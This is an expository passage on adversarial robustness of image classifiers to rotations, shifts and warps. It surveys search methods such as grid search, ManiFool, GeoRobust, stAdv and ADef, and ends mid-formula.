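# Adversarial training against rotations, translations and other spatial transformations

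## Spatial transformations and the training problem they pose

Adversarial training against spatial transformations trains an image classifier to give the right label even after a picture is slightly rotated, shifted or warped. These transformations move image content to new positions, whereas added noise changes the pixel values directly. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees can change the label a neural network gives it, even though people hardly notice the tilt. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a standard network that correctly labelled 92.6% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They found that, for all but 2.8% of the test images, some combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels produced a wrong label.

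Most of the founding results date from 2015 to 2022 and come from small networks, often on small pictures, so their exact percentages reflect the models of that period. At least a milder form of the failure persists in newer models. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested a more recent classifier on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when each image was scored under its worst whole-pixel shift. In an example from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a baseline model labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker.

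### Adversarial examples and the pixel-noise version of the problem

A classifier takes an image x, scores each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its scores depend on a large set of adjustable weights, w. The loss L(w, x, y) grows as the score for the correct label y falls. Ordinary training adjusts w until the average loss over the training images is small.

An adversarial example is an altered image that looks like the original and gets a different label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write this as three conditions: the classifier labels x correctly, it labels the altered image x̂ differently, and the distance D(x, x̂) is at most some limit ε. The third condition is the awkward one, because somebody has to choose D. The usual choice is an Lp norm of the difference between the two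 images:

‖x − x̂‖p = ( Σ |xi − x̂i|^p )^(1/p)

The sum runs over all the pixel values. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L0 is the number of values that changed. A change that stays under such a limit is an Lp-bounded perturbation.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training objective on this idea:

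min over w of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. For each image, the inner maximization looks for the δ in S with the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the images. Adversarial training alternates between searching for a bad perturbation of each image in a batch and taking a normal training step on the perturbed images. If the loss were small at the true maximum for an image, no perturbation in S could fool the network on it. In practice, training uses only the worst perturbation that the search found, so a small loss there doesn't rule out a worse one that the search may have missed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and 8/255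 has become a common limit.

### A rotation and a shift in three numbers

For rotations and translations the attacker has far less to choose. Engstrom and colleagues use an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), content at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The transformation rotates the image about its centre, then translates it. For example, a 30-degree rotation followed by a horizontal shift of 3 pixels moves a point from (10, 0) to (11.66, 5), measured in pixels from the centre.

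Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits), and 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Over most of the picture, the largest rotation moves the content much farther than the largest shift. At the corner of a CIFAR-10 image, about 22 pixels from the centre, a 30-degree rotation moves the content by about 11 pixels. The standard CIFAR-10 network kept 66.2% accuracy against the worst shift alone, but only 24.7% against the worst rotation alone.

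Robustness to one kind of movement also does not guarantee robustness to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging features over all positions in the image greatly improved robustness to translation but did not significantly improve robustness to rotation or scaling. A transformation set therefore has to include each kind of movement it is meant to cover.

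The set of transformations can have more than three parameters. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, for a total of six. General warps require a flow field, which specifies a displacement vector for every pixel.

### Between the pixels and past the border

The point in the example landed at 11.66, and images have no column 11.66. Software gets round this by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image it undoes the shift, turns back by θ, and arrives at a source point (a, b) in the old image, usually somewhere between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of those four. The formula comes from Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, who designed a module with which a network can warp its own input:

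V = Σ U(n, m) · max(0, 1 − |a − m|) · max(0, 1 − |b − n|)

U(n, m) is the old value in row n and column m, and V is the new value. A pixel one or more rows or columns away from the source point gets a weight of zero. If the source point lies exactly on a row, at column 11.66, V is 0.34 times the value in column 11 plus 0.66 times the value in column 12.

This averaging makes the transformed image differentiable in the angle and the shifts. As the source point moves right, the new value changes at a steady rate, equal to the value in column 12 minus the value in column 11. The source point moves smoothly with θ, δu and δv, so the chain rule can carry the gradient from the loss through the pixel values and source points to these three parameters. If the software copied the nearest pixel instead, each value would stay constant and then jump, and the slope would be zero almost everywhere. Bilinear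 interpolation still has kinks where the source point crosses a pixel centre, and there Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients, a standard substitute for the missing derivative. For rotations and shifts, however, the gradient is usually a poor guide to the worst transformation.

Some source points fall outside the original image, and the resulting gaps are usually filled with black. This is harmless on MNIST, where the background is already black, as Barbany Mayor points out. A rotated photograph, however, gets black wedges at its corners and loses some content at its edges. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this causes the errors by placing each picture on a larger black canvas before moving it, so that nothing was cut off. They found that lost content does not explain the failures, since the standard CIFAR-10 network, retrained on such pictures, still scored only 6.6% against the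 worst transformation, and the ImageNet network scored 15.4%, down from 31.4%.

The way empty borders are filled affects training. Engstrom and colleagues also tried mirror padding, which reflects the image at its border. Accuracy dropped significantly when a network trained with one kind of filling was tested with the other. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) raise the concern that a network may learn to infer the rotation angle from the black edges. Michaeli and Soudry avoid empty borders in their main tests by using cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side come back in on the other. These shifts keep all the original pixels and add no new ones, but they create images that no camera produces.

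### The min-max objective over a transformation set

Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the image after rotation, shift and interpolation. The training problem becomes

min over w of E [ max over (δu, δv, θ) ∈ S of L(w, T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) ]

S is now the set of transformations. It always contains the identity transformation, so the inner maximum is never below the loss on the original image. The problem has the same structure that Mądry and colleagues gave for pixel noise, and only the inner maximization differs.

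| Part of the objective | Pixel noise | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker picks | One number per colour value, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image | Three numbers |
| How the choice changes the image | Addition: x + δ | Moving and resampling: T(x; δu, δv, θ) |
| Allowed set S | A ball around zero, such as all changes up to 8/255 | A box, such as ±3 pixels and ±30 degrees |
| Unit of the limit | Brightness | Distance and angle |
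| Label, loss, outer minimization | y, L, min over w | The same |

A tester can try a dense grid of combinations of the three spatial parameters, but not of 3,072 pixel values. A simple picture shows why a network's robustness to pixel noise does not include robustness to small shifts.

### One pixel of movement, measured in brightness

A 32 by 32 image can consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, a person still sees the same stripes, but black columns replace white ones and white columns replace black ones. Only the first column, where the shift leaves a gap, may keep its old value, so at least 992 of the 1,024 pixels change, each by the full range from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance between the two images is therefore 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. The L2 distance, counting three colour channels, is at least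 54.6 out of a possible 55.4.

The stripes are an extreme case. Away from the border, the L∞ size of a one-pixel horizontal shift equals the largest difference between horizontal neighbours, so a blurry sky may stay within the limit, but any picture with one sharp edge exceeds it. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes in two ordinary 32-by-32-pixel photographs, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly rotated or shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87, roughly 28 times 8/255.

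Enlarging the L∞ ball to include shifts would also let in images with nothing left to recognize. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can identify. Including the shift of the striped image requires a limit of 1. An L∞ ball small enough to be useful therefore leaves out even a one-pixel shift of most pictures.

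A change that is small in Lp norm can also alter what people see. In an online study, Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of a handwritten digit's pixels to mislead people, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and people then named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people also notice when an important edge is removed, though this too is a small change in Lp norm. Habit seems to explain much of the norm's popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

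Shifts can also erase image content. Shifting the striped image by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation averages each black column with a white neighbour, which produces the same uniform grey away from the border.

### How far a picture may turn

Both objectives keep the label y fixed while the image changes, even if y is no longer correct. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, but if the transformation set included that rotation, training would push the network to classify the 9 as a 6. The set must therefore include only transformations that preserve the correct label, and people have to judge which ones do.

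Published work mostly sets these limits by informal judgement. Engstrom and colleagues kept the range "relatively small" to keep the images visually similar, and Barbany Mayor describes his limits as handcrafted. Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier need only withstand changes that would not fool a person, and that large rotations, such as an upside-down tower, are rare anyway. They suggest setting the limit by showing people rotated images and finding the range of angles over which they still name the content about equally fast. Their own experiments use limits of 30 degrees for rotation and 3 pixels for translation. The right limit surely also depends on the class, since a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9 but leaves an 8 looking the same, yet the usual S allows the same range of transformations for every image.

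Another complication is that photographs are already tilted by an unknown amount. Suppose house numbers naturally occur at tilts between −15 and +15 degrees. The search needs a range of ±30 degrees to reach every natural tilt from every other. But it can then rotate a picture that already tilts by 15 degrees to 45 degrees, outside the natural range. Yang and colleagues accept this and treat the training loss as an upper bound on the loss that matters.

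### Natural, random and grid accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the classifier labels correctly. Random accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly when each gets a single random transformation. Grid accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every transformation on a fixed grid. The grid of Engstrom and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues also use, combines 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, giving 775 versions of each image. The standard CIFAR-10 network has 92.6% natural, 60.9% random and 2.8% grid accuracy. On ImageNet the figures are 76.0%, 63.4% and 31.4%.

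Random accuracy can be much higher than grid accuracy because most images fail on only a small part of the grid. A network that classified 95% of the versions of every image correctly could have a grid accuracy of zero.

Random augmentation is the training counterpart of evaluating on random transformations. It trains on one randomly drawn transformation of each image, without searching for a bad one. This effectively replaces the inner maximum in the objective with an average, which can be low even when the loss at a few angles is very high.

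Grid accuracy is an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy over the full range of transformations, because the classifier may fail between grid points. Yang and colleagues tested some of their networks on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, and accuracy fell only slightly.

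## Searching for the worst rotation or shift, 2015 to 2019

Measuring grid accuracy takes 775 runs of the classifier for every image. That is practical for a single test, but training would have to repeat it for every image at every pass through the data. Researchers therefore looked for ways to find a bad transformation with less computation. Trying ten random rotations and shifts worked better than using the gradient, even though the gradient works well for pixel noise.

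### The smallest transformation that changes the label

The earliest of these searches did not look for the worst transformation within fixed limits. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, looked for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted label. Write x_τ for the image x after a transformation τ, e for the identity transformation, and f(x) for the predicted label. The score of an image is

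Δ(x) = min over τ of d(e, τ) / ‖x‖,  subject to f(x_τ) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a distance between transformations and ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image. A high score means the image can be transformed a lot before its predicted label changes. The classifier's invariance score is the average score over many images.

The hard part is choosing d. Rotations are measured in degrees and shifts in pixels, so adding them makes little sense. The L2 distance between the original and transformed images avoids mixing units, but it can fail to distinguish small transformations from large ones. When a small white bar moves across a black background, the L2 distance stops growing once the bar clears its old position. A bar that has just cleared it then counts as equally far away as one that has crossed the picture and turned on its side.

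Fawzi and Frossard used the geodesic distance instead, which is the length of the shortest route through the transformed images. If γ(t) is a path of transformations from the identity at t = 0 to τ at t = 1, its length is

∫₀¹ ‖ d/dt x_γ(t) ‖ dt

The integral adds up the small pixel changes along the way, so the distance keeps growing as the bar moves. A score of 1.5 means these changes total one and a half times the norm of the image.

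Manitest searches for the nearest label change on a grid of transformation parameters, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. It works outwards from the identity using Fast Marching, a close relative of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. In each round it takes the nearest unvisited grid point and runs the classifier on the corresponding image. It stops if the label has changed, and otherwise updates the distances of the neighbouring points and continues. Since it visits points in order of distance, the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid, up to the error in the computed distances. It can still miss a label change confined to a few degrees between two grid points.

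The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 values per parameter, a full grid has 400 points for two parameters, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six. Manitest stops early and so visits only part of the grid, but its computation still grows exponentially.

Fawzi and Frossard found that classifiers with similar accuracy on MNIST can differ in invariance. A small convolutional network and a classifier built on scattering transforms, a fixed set of filters designed to tolerate deformation, had test errors of 0.7% and 0.8% but translation invariance scores of 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased the invariance score. Even for the three-layer network, an image with an average score looked almost identical to the transformed copy that the network labeled differently.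 Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### ManiFool: following the gradient along the transformed images

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, kept the same target but searched for it with gradients instead of a grid. Their algorithm, ManiFool, is named after the manifold of transformed images, the surface that an image traces out in the space of all images as its angle, shifts and other parameters vary. The algorithm moves along this surface towards the point where the label changes.

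In the simplest case, the classifier has two classes, and its output g(x) is positive for the original label and negative for the other. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient ∇g(x), which measures how g responds to a small change in each pixel. The opposite direction, −∇g(x), lowers g fastest, but following it would add noise to the picture without turning or shifting it.
2. Find the mix of small turns and shifts that comes closest to this pixel change. Let J be a matrix with one column per parameter, where each column holds the pixel changes that a tiny change in that parameter causes. The best mix, in the least-squares sense, is u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇g(x).
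3. Scale u to the step size that lowers g the most, and add a fraction of the previous step as momentum. Both measures make it less likely that the search gets stuck at a local minimum of g.
4. Convert u into a transformation, exp(Σ uj Gj), and warp the image with it. Each Gj is a matrix that generates one kind of movement, such as rotation. Adding the pixel changes Ju directly would give something like a faint double exposure, whereas the warp produces a properly transformed image, back on the manifold.
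5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image.

The final transformation combines all the small ones. In step 2, Jᵀ∇g(x) is the gradient with respect to the angle and shifts. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ rescales it so that a degree of rotation and a pixel of shift are each measured by how much they change this picture.

With more than two classes, ManiFool runs once against each of the most likely other labels and keeps the closest transformation that changes the label. It measures geodesic distance along the direct path from the original image to the final one, by adding up the L2 distances between closely spaced images. A shorter path may exist, but finding it would require a grid again. The invariance score is again an average over many images, with each distance divided by the norm of its image.

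Kanbak and colleagues compared the two searches using 1,000 MNIST images and a small convolutional network. They used the same distance measure for both, so a lower score means a better search.

| Transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (2 parameters) | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Translation and rotation (3) | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
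| Translation and scaling (3) | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Translation, rotation and scaling (4) | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

The label-changing transformations that ManiFool found were 1% to 9% farther from the original image than those Manitest found, but for transformations with three or four parameters, ManiFool took at most a fifth of the time. This speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to measure the invariance of networks trained on ImageNet, and they found that deeper networks were more invariant than shallower ones in the same family.

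Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool for an early form of adversarial training. They took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued its training on images that ManiFool had transformed just far enough to change the label. The transformations were affine, which include shear and scaling as well as rotation and shift. One extra pass through the data raised the invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass on images with random transformations, matched in size to the median of ManiFool's, gave 1.55. An extra pass on the original images gave 1.10, so additional training alone does not explain the gain.

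The fine-tuned network also made over 20% fewer errors on moderate random transformations, and it lost 0.6% in ordinary test accuracy. These results are encouraging, but ManiFool was used to produce both the training images and the final score, so a network that had only become harder to fool with ManiFool would also have scored well.

### Gradient, grid and ten random draws

Engstrom and colleagues went back to fixed limits and ran three searches over the same set of rotations and shifts.

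The gradient search, spatial PGD, starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step is 1% of the parameter range, and the search stays within the limits. The grid search tries all 775 grid points. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the worst. The gradient search needs access to the network's internals, while the other two need only its outputs.

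The table gives a standard network's accuracy under each search, so lower numbers mean a stronger search. It includes natural and random accuracy for comparison.

| Dataset | Natural | One random draw | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid, 775 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

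Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets, with a small fraction of the computation. The CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy is at most 2.8%, but it kept 62.7% under the gradient search, so testing with gradients alone would have made it seem fairly robust.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the 200 steps did almost no better than a single random draw, which makes the result look even stranger. Poor local maxima can't fully account for this, because a search that only moved uphill would end with a loss at least as high as at its start and should have caused at least some additional errors. Perhaps the fixed-size steps overshot narrow peaks, or many searches barely moved. Restarting from ten random points and keeping the worst transformation found along the way would have made the gradient search at least as strong as worst-of-10,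 but it would have taken far more computation.

The weakness also appears with other networks. Yang and colleagues ran a gradient attack against networks they had trained with spatial PGD. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 91.8% natural accuracy and 89.9% under the gradient attack, but only 69.7% on the grid. On SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, the corresponding figures were 96.1%, 95.5% and 87.3%. The same gradient search was still useful during training.

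### What the loss looks like

To see why gradients fail, Engstrom and colleagues took a few random images from each dataset and plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. For pixel noise, earlier work had found that gradient searches from different starting points end at similar, high losses. The plots for rotation and shift instead show a rugged surface with many local maxima, most of them low. From most starting points, a gradient search stops at one of these low peaks because the gradient there is zero. On MNIST, the surface has fewer peaks but large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction.

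A second set of plots covers 50 random ImageNet images and marks every angle at which the network misclassifies each image. The errors come in separate patches, rather than one solid block at either end of the range. A network may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on and then fail again. Yang and colleagues found similarly patchy errors in 100 CIFAR-10 images, even for some networks trained on transformed images.

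Gradient search over a few parameters can be thought of as a random draw with a somewhat larger target. Along a single axis, such as the angle, uphill steps lead to the top of whichever hill the search started on, so the search succeeds only if its random start is on the slope of a hill high enough to fool the network. It takes 200 times as much computation as a single random draw.

### Do few parameters make it worse?

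Engstrom and colleagues suggest that gradient methods struggle partly because rotations and shifts have so few parameters. This is plausible because the loss at a local maximum must fall in every direction, so a single rising direction is enough to escape. With three parameters, there are only three axes along which the loss might still rise, while pixel noise has thousands. The researchers also note that gradient methods do succeed on smooth warps that displace each pixel separately, which have far more parameters than a rotation.

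Kanbak and colleagues' comparison varies the number of parameters, so it offers a rough test, though four results from one small MNIST network can't settle the matter. ManiFool's score was 9% above Manitest's with two parameters, 5% and 7% above with three, and 1% above with four. The gradient search got closer to the grid search as parameters were added, which is consistent with the suggestion. But the grid search may also have become worse, which would narrow the gap without any improvement in the gradient search. Each additional parameter gives the smallest transformation that changes the label another way to fall between grid points.

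A competing explanation is the size of the transformation set. A 30-degree rotation moves edges across many pixels, so the loss can rise and fall several times as the image turns, whereas pixel noise of up to 8/255 leaves every edge in place. Engstrom and colleagues report gradient results only for all three parameters together over the full range, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations. A simple first test would be to run the same gradient search with a range of 3 degrees instead of 30.

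### The case for and against ManiFool

ManiFool also uses gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues argue that with a loss surface this rugged, nobody knows how close its results are to those of an exhaustive search. They also argue that a geodesic distance is harder to interpret than a limit in degrees and pixels. They find ManiFool's fine-tuning less effective than their own training on the worst of ten random draws, and attribute this to the obstacles that gradient methods face.

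Some of this criticism seems too harsh. ManiFool was compared with Manitest, which is close to an exhaustive search, and came within 9% of it. Its task is also easier than spatial PGD's, because it starts from the untransformed image and only needs to reach the nearest label change, not find the highest loss in a wide range. It chooses a new step size each time, uses momentum, and makes a separate attempt for each of several rival labels. The fine-tuning comparison is also loose, since Kanbak and colleagues trained for a few extra passes on affine transformations and measured distances, while Engstrom and colleagues trained from scratch on rotations and shifts and measured grid accuracy.

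The main objection still stands for photographs. ManiFool was checked against Manitest only on MNIST, where the loss surface has the fewest local maxima, and not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. If the search misses the smallest transformation that changes the label and finds a larger one, the network looks more robust than it is. The ranking of ImageNet networks could therefore partly reflect how hard their loss surfaces are to search.

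### The odds of a random draw

Worst-of-10 does well because many images fail on a large part of the transformation set. Let p be the share of the set that fools the network on a given image. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten draws succeeds is 89% for p = 0.2, 18% for p = 0.02 and about 1.3% for p = 1/775. Reaching a 90% chance takes 11 draws for p = 0.2 and 114 for p = 0.02.

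The accuracies in the table above show that p varies widely between images. The standard CIFAR-10 network gets 39% of randomly transformed images wrong, so p averages 0.39. If p were 0.39 for every image, accuracy on the worst of ten draws would be 0.61^10, or 0.7%, but the measured accuracy is 20.1%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1.0%, while the measured accuracy is 47.8%. Errors must therefore be concentrated on some images, while others fail rarely or never. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted failures directly. Most images fail at only a few grid points, but a significant fraction fail at 20% or more of them.

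Ten draws therefore find errors on images with large p but miss most of those with small p. Many MNIST images have small p. The standard network fails on only 6% of random transformations, yet the grid search lowers its accuracy to 26.0%, far below the 73.3% under worst-of-10.

The grid also tests many shifts at their limits, which a random draw almost never reaches exactly. With five values for each shift, 16 of the 25 pairs have at least one shift at its limit. Barbany Mayor believes the most damaging transformations usually lie near these limits. If he is right, a random search with the same number of tries would do somewhat worse than the grid.

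### How much 775 points miss

The grid's points are 2 degrees apart in angle and, on CIFAR-10, 1.5 pixels apart in shift. The angles that fool a network are patchy, which suggests that some errors lie between the grid points. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. With this grid, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, for example from 68.1% to 65.7%. It fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and by 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN.

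Yang and colleagues kept the coarser grid, which is reasonable for comparing training methods, since the main differences between methods are much larger than the drops in accuracy from using the finer grid. But the drops look less negligible as a share of the images that had passed. One CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.6%, so about 6% of the images that had seemed safe were not. If the finer grid's ten shift values are evenly spaced, they don't include zero, so it lacks many of the coarser grid's 775 points, and searching both grids could find more errors than searching either alone.

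The check covers only networks trained for spatial robustness on small images. This gap hardly matters for the standard CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy of 2.8% could not fall much further. The ImageNet result is more doubtful. The five shifts tried across ±24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, so the standard network's accuracy of 31.4% could be noticeably too high.

### Evolution strategies

If gradients are misleading and grid searches take too much computation, a search could instead use earlier guesses to choose new ones. Barbany Mayor tried this in 2020 with evolution strategies, which improve a candidate by random variation and selection. His simpler version keeps the worst transformation found so far and draws a new one from a bell curve centred on it. If the new one is at least as bad for the network, it becomes the new centre and the curve widens by a factor of 1.5. Otherwise the curve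 narrows slightly, so that four failures undo the widening from one success.

Ten steps of this search reduced a standard MNIST network's accuracy to 37.6%. Ten independent random draws reduced it to 27.2%, and the grid reduced it to 0.0%. The grid figure is lower than Engstrom and colleagues' because he tested a different network. A hundred steps of the search did no better than ten. The search starts at the untransformed image and samples around the best transformation found so far, so it probably explores extreme transformations too little, and it seems to get stuck much as gradient-based search does.

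The evolution strategy did better during training, where Barbany Mayor stored the worst transformation of each image and resumed the search from there at the next pass. With 50 steps per image, the trained network reached 90.1% grid accuracy, compared with 87.2% for a network trained on the worst of ten random draws. But the 50-step search used five times as many runs of the classifier, and he did not train a network with 50 random draws. With ten steps, the evolution strategy reached 86.2%, slightly below the network trained on random draws.

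With all six affine parameters, the method became unstable. Two of three training runs roughly matched the network trained on random draws, and the third did much worse. A more elaborate version called CMA-ES, which also learns which parameters should vary together, failed. In its main form, it produced networks that classified only 9.8% of ordinary digits correctly, no better than guessing.

### Dividing the transformation set

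A later method searches the whole set but puts more effort into some parts than others. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts DIRECT, a general optimization algorithm from 1993, into a tool named GeoRobust. The tool minimizes the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the network has made an error.

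GeoRobust treats the transformation set as a box and computes the margin at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides, computes the margin at the centre of each new piece, and decides which pieces to cut further. If the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance, it can't fall below m − Kσ within a piece whose centre has margin m and whose longest side has half-length σ. The piece with the lowest bound is the most promising. K is unknown, so DIRECT cuts every piece that would have the lowest bound for some value of K. A large K leads to cuts in big, unexplored pieces, and a small K leads to cuts in pieces close to the best result so far. GeoRobust cuts several extra pieces per round, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images at once in little extra time.

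Since the algorithm eventually cuts every piece, it can't stay trapped at a local optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the gap to the true minimum is smaller than K(T + 1)^(−1/n), provided K is finite for the network. This guarantee is weak in practice because halving the bound with three parameters takes about eight times as many rounds, the same exponential growth as with a grid.

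The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with 74% accuracy on unmodified images. They allowed rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. When all three were combined, accuracy fell to 46% under both GeoRobust and a large grid search, but only to 49% under random search. For rotation alone, accuracy was 58% under all three methods, so random search does worse only as parameters are added. GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image for four parameters.

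Wang and colleagues also report "verified" accuracy, but the term is too strong. To count an image as verified, GeoRobust estimates how low the margin could still go, using the steepest slope it has measured in place of K. A steeper slope may lie between the sampled points, so the estimate is not a proof. It can also be loose. In their comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 kept 54.0% accuracy against the transformations GeoRobust found, but only 31.1% of images counted as verified. For the 23% of images in between, the search had neither found an error nor ruled one out by its own standard.

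Even a search that takes seconds per image is too slow for training. On CIFAR-10, GeoRobust took 0.72 seconds per image to search a single parameter. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps with 64 images each. At one search per image, that would be about 5.1 million searches, which would take six weeks at GeoRobust's speed. Engstrom and colleagues report that drawing ten random transformations per image makes training only about six times slower.

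## Networks trained against pixel noise fail under warps and rotations, 2017 to 2018

Searching for bad rotations and shifts takes a lot of computation, which could be avoided if training against pixel noise also protected networks against movement. Such training might produce sturdier features in general, but even a one-pixel shift usually changes a picture far more than the noise limit allows. In 2017 and 2018, three groups attacked noise-trained networks, two with smooth warps and one with rotations and shifts. Training on noise gave partial protection against warps and hardly any against rotations, and on MNIST it made shifts much more damaging.

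### stAdv: a displacement for every pixel

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack called stAdv that moves each pixel separately. For every pixel of the new image, the flow field holds two numbers, Δu and Δv, which point back to the place in the original image where the pixel gets its colour. A pixel at (u′, v′) takes its colour from the source point

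(u, v) = (u′ + Δu, v′ + Δv)

The source point usually falls between pixels, so stAdv computes the colour by bilinear interpolation, as is done for rotations. A 32 by 32 image needs 2,048 displacement numbers, while a rotation and shift needs only three.

The attack chooses a wrong label t and looks for the flow field f that minimizes

L_adv(f) + λ · L_flow(f)

L_adv is the misclassification loss. If g_c is the network's score for class c on the warped image, then

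L_adv = max( max over c ≠ t of g_c − g_t, 0 )

This is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds t's score. It drops to zero once t has the highest score. After that, the attack can improve its objective only by making the warp smoother, not by making the network more confident in its error.

L_flow measures how unevenly the pixels move:

L_flow = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, √( (Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))² )

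This quantity is the total variation of the flow field. It penalizes differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels, so shifting the whole picture by 3 pixels adds no penalty, but rotating it adds a large one. When an image rotates by θ, the displacements of two adjacent pixels differ by 2 sin(θ/2), which is 0.52 pixels at 30 degrees. With four neighbours per pixel, this adds up to about 2,050 over a CIFAR-10 image. Xiao and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.05 in their main experiments, so a 30-degree rotation would add about 103 to the objective, in the same units as the class scores. A one-degree rotation would add 3.5. The attack therefore favours small local bends over rotations, and a network that resists it may still fail on rotated images.

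Xiao and colleagues minimized the objective with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients and adjusts its steps accordingly. A line search shortens any step that doesn't lower the objective enough.

On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled an undefended ResNet-32 on 99.56% of images and a much larger network, a wide ResNet-34, on 98.84%. The largest displacements were near the edges of objects. Blurring the warped images with a 3 by 3 average restored the correct label for only about half. When Xiao and colleagues built the blur into the network and attacked it again, stAdv succeeded nearly every time.

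### ADef: one small step after another

The algorithm in *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) computes a small warp that should be just large enough to change the image's label, then applies it. If the label has not changed, the algorithm repeats these steps from the warped image.

Let m be the score of a rival label minus the score of the correct one, so m is negative as long as the network is right. For each pixel p, the algorithm computes a vector D(p), which shows how m responds when that pixel's source point moves. D(p) is the product of two slopes: how fast m changes with the pixel's value, and how fast the image changes around the pixel. A displacement field f should then change m by roughly Σ D(p) · f(p). The smallest field, in the least-squares sense, that should bring m up to zero is

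f(p) = −m · D(p) / Σ |D(q)|²

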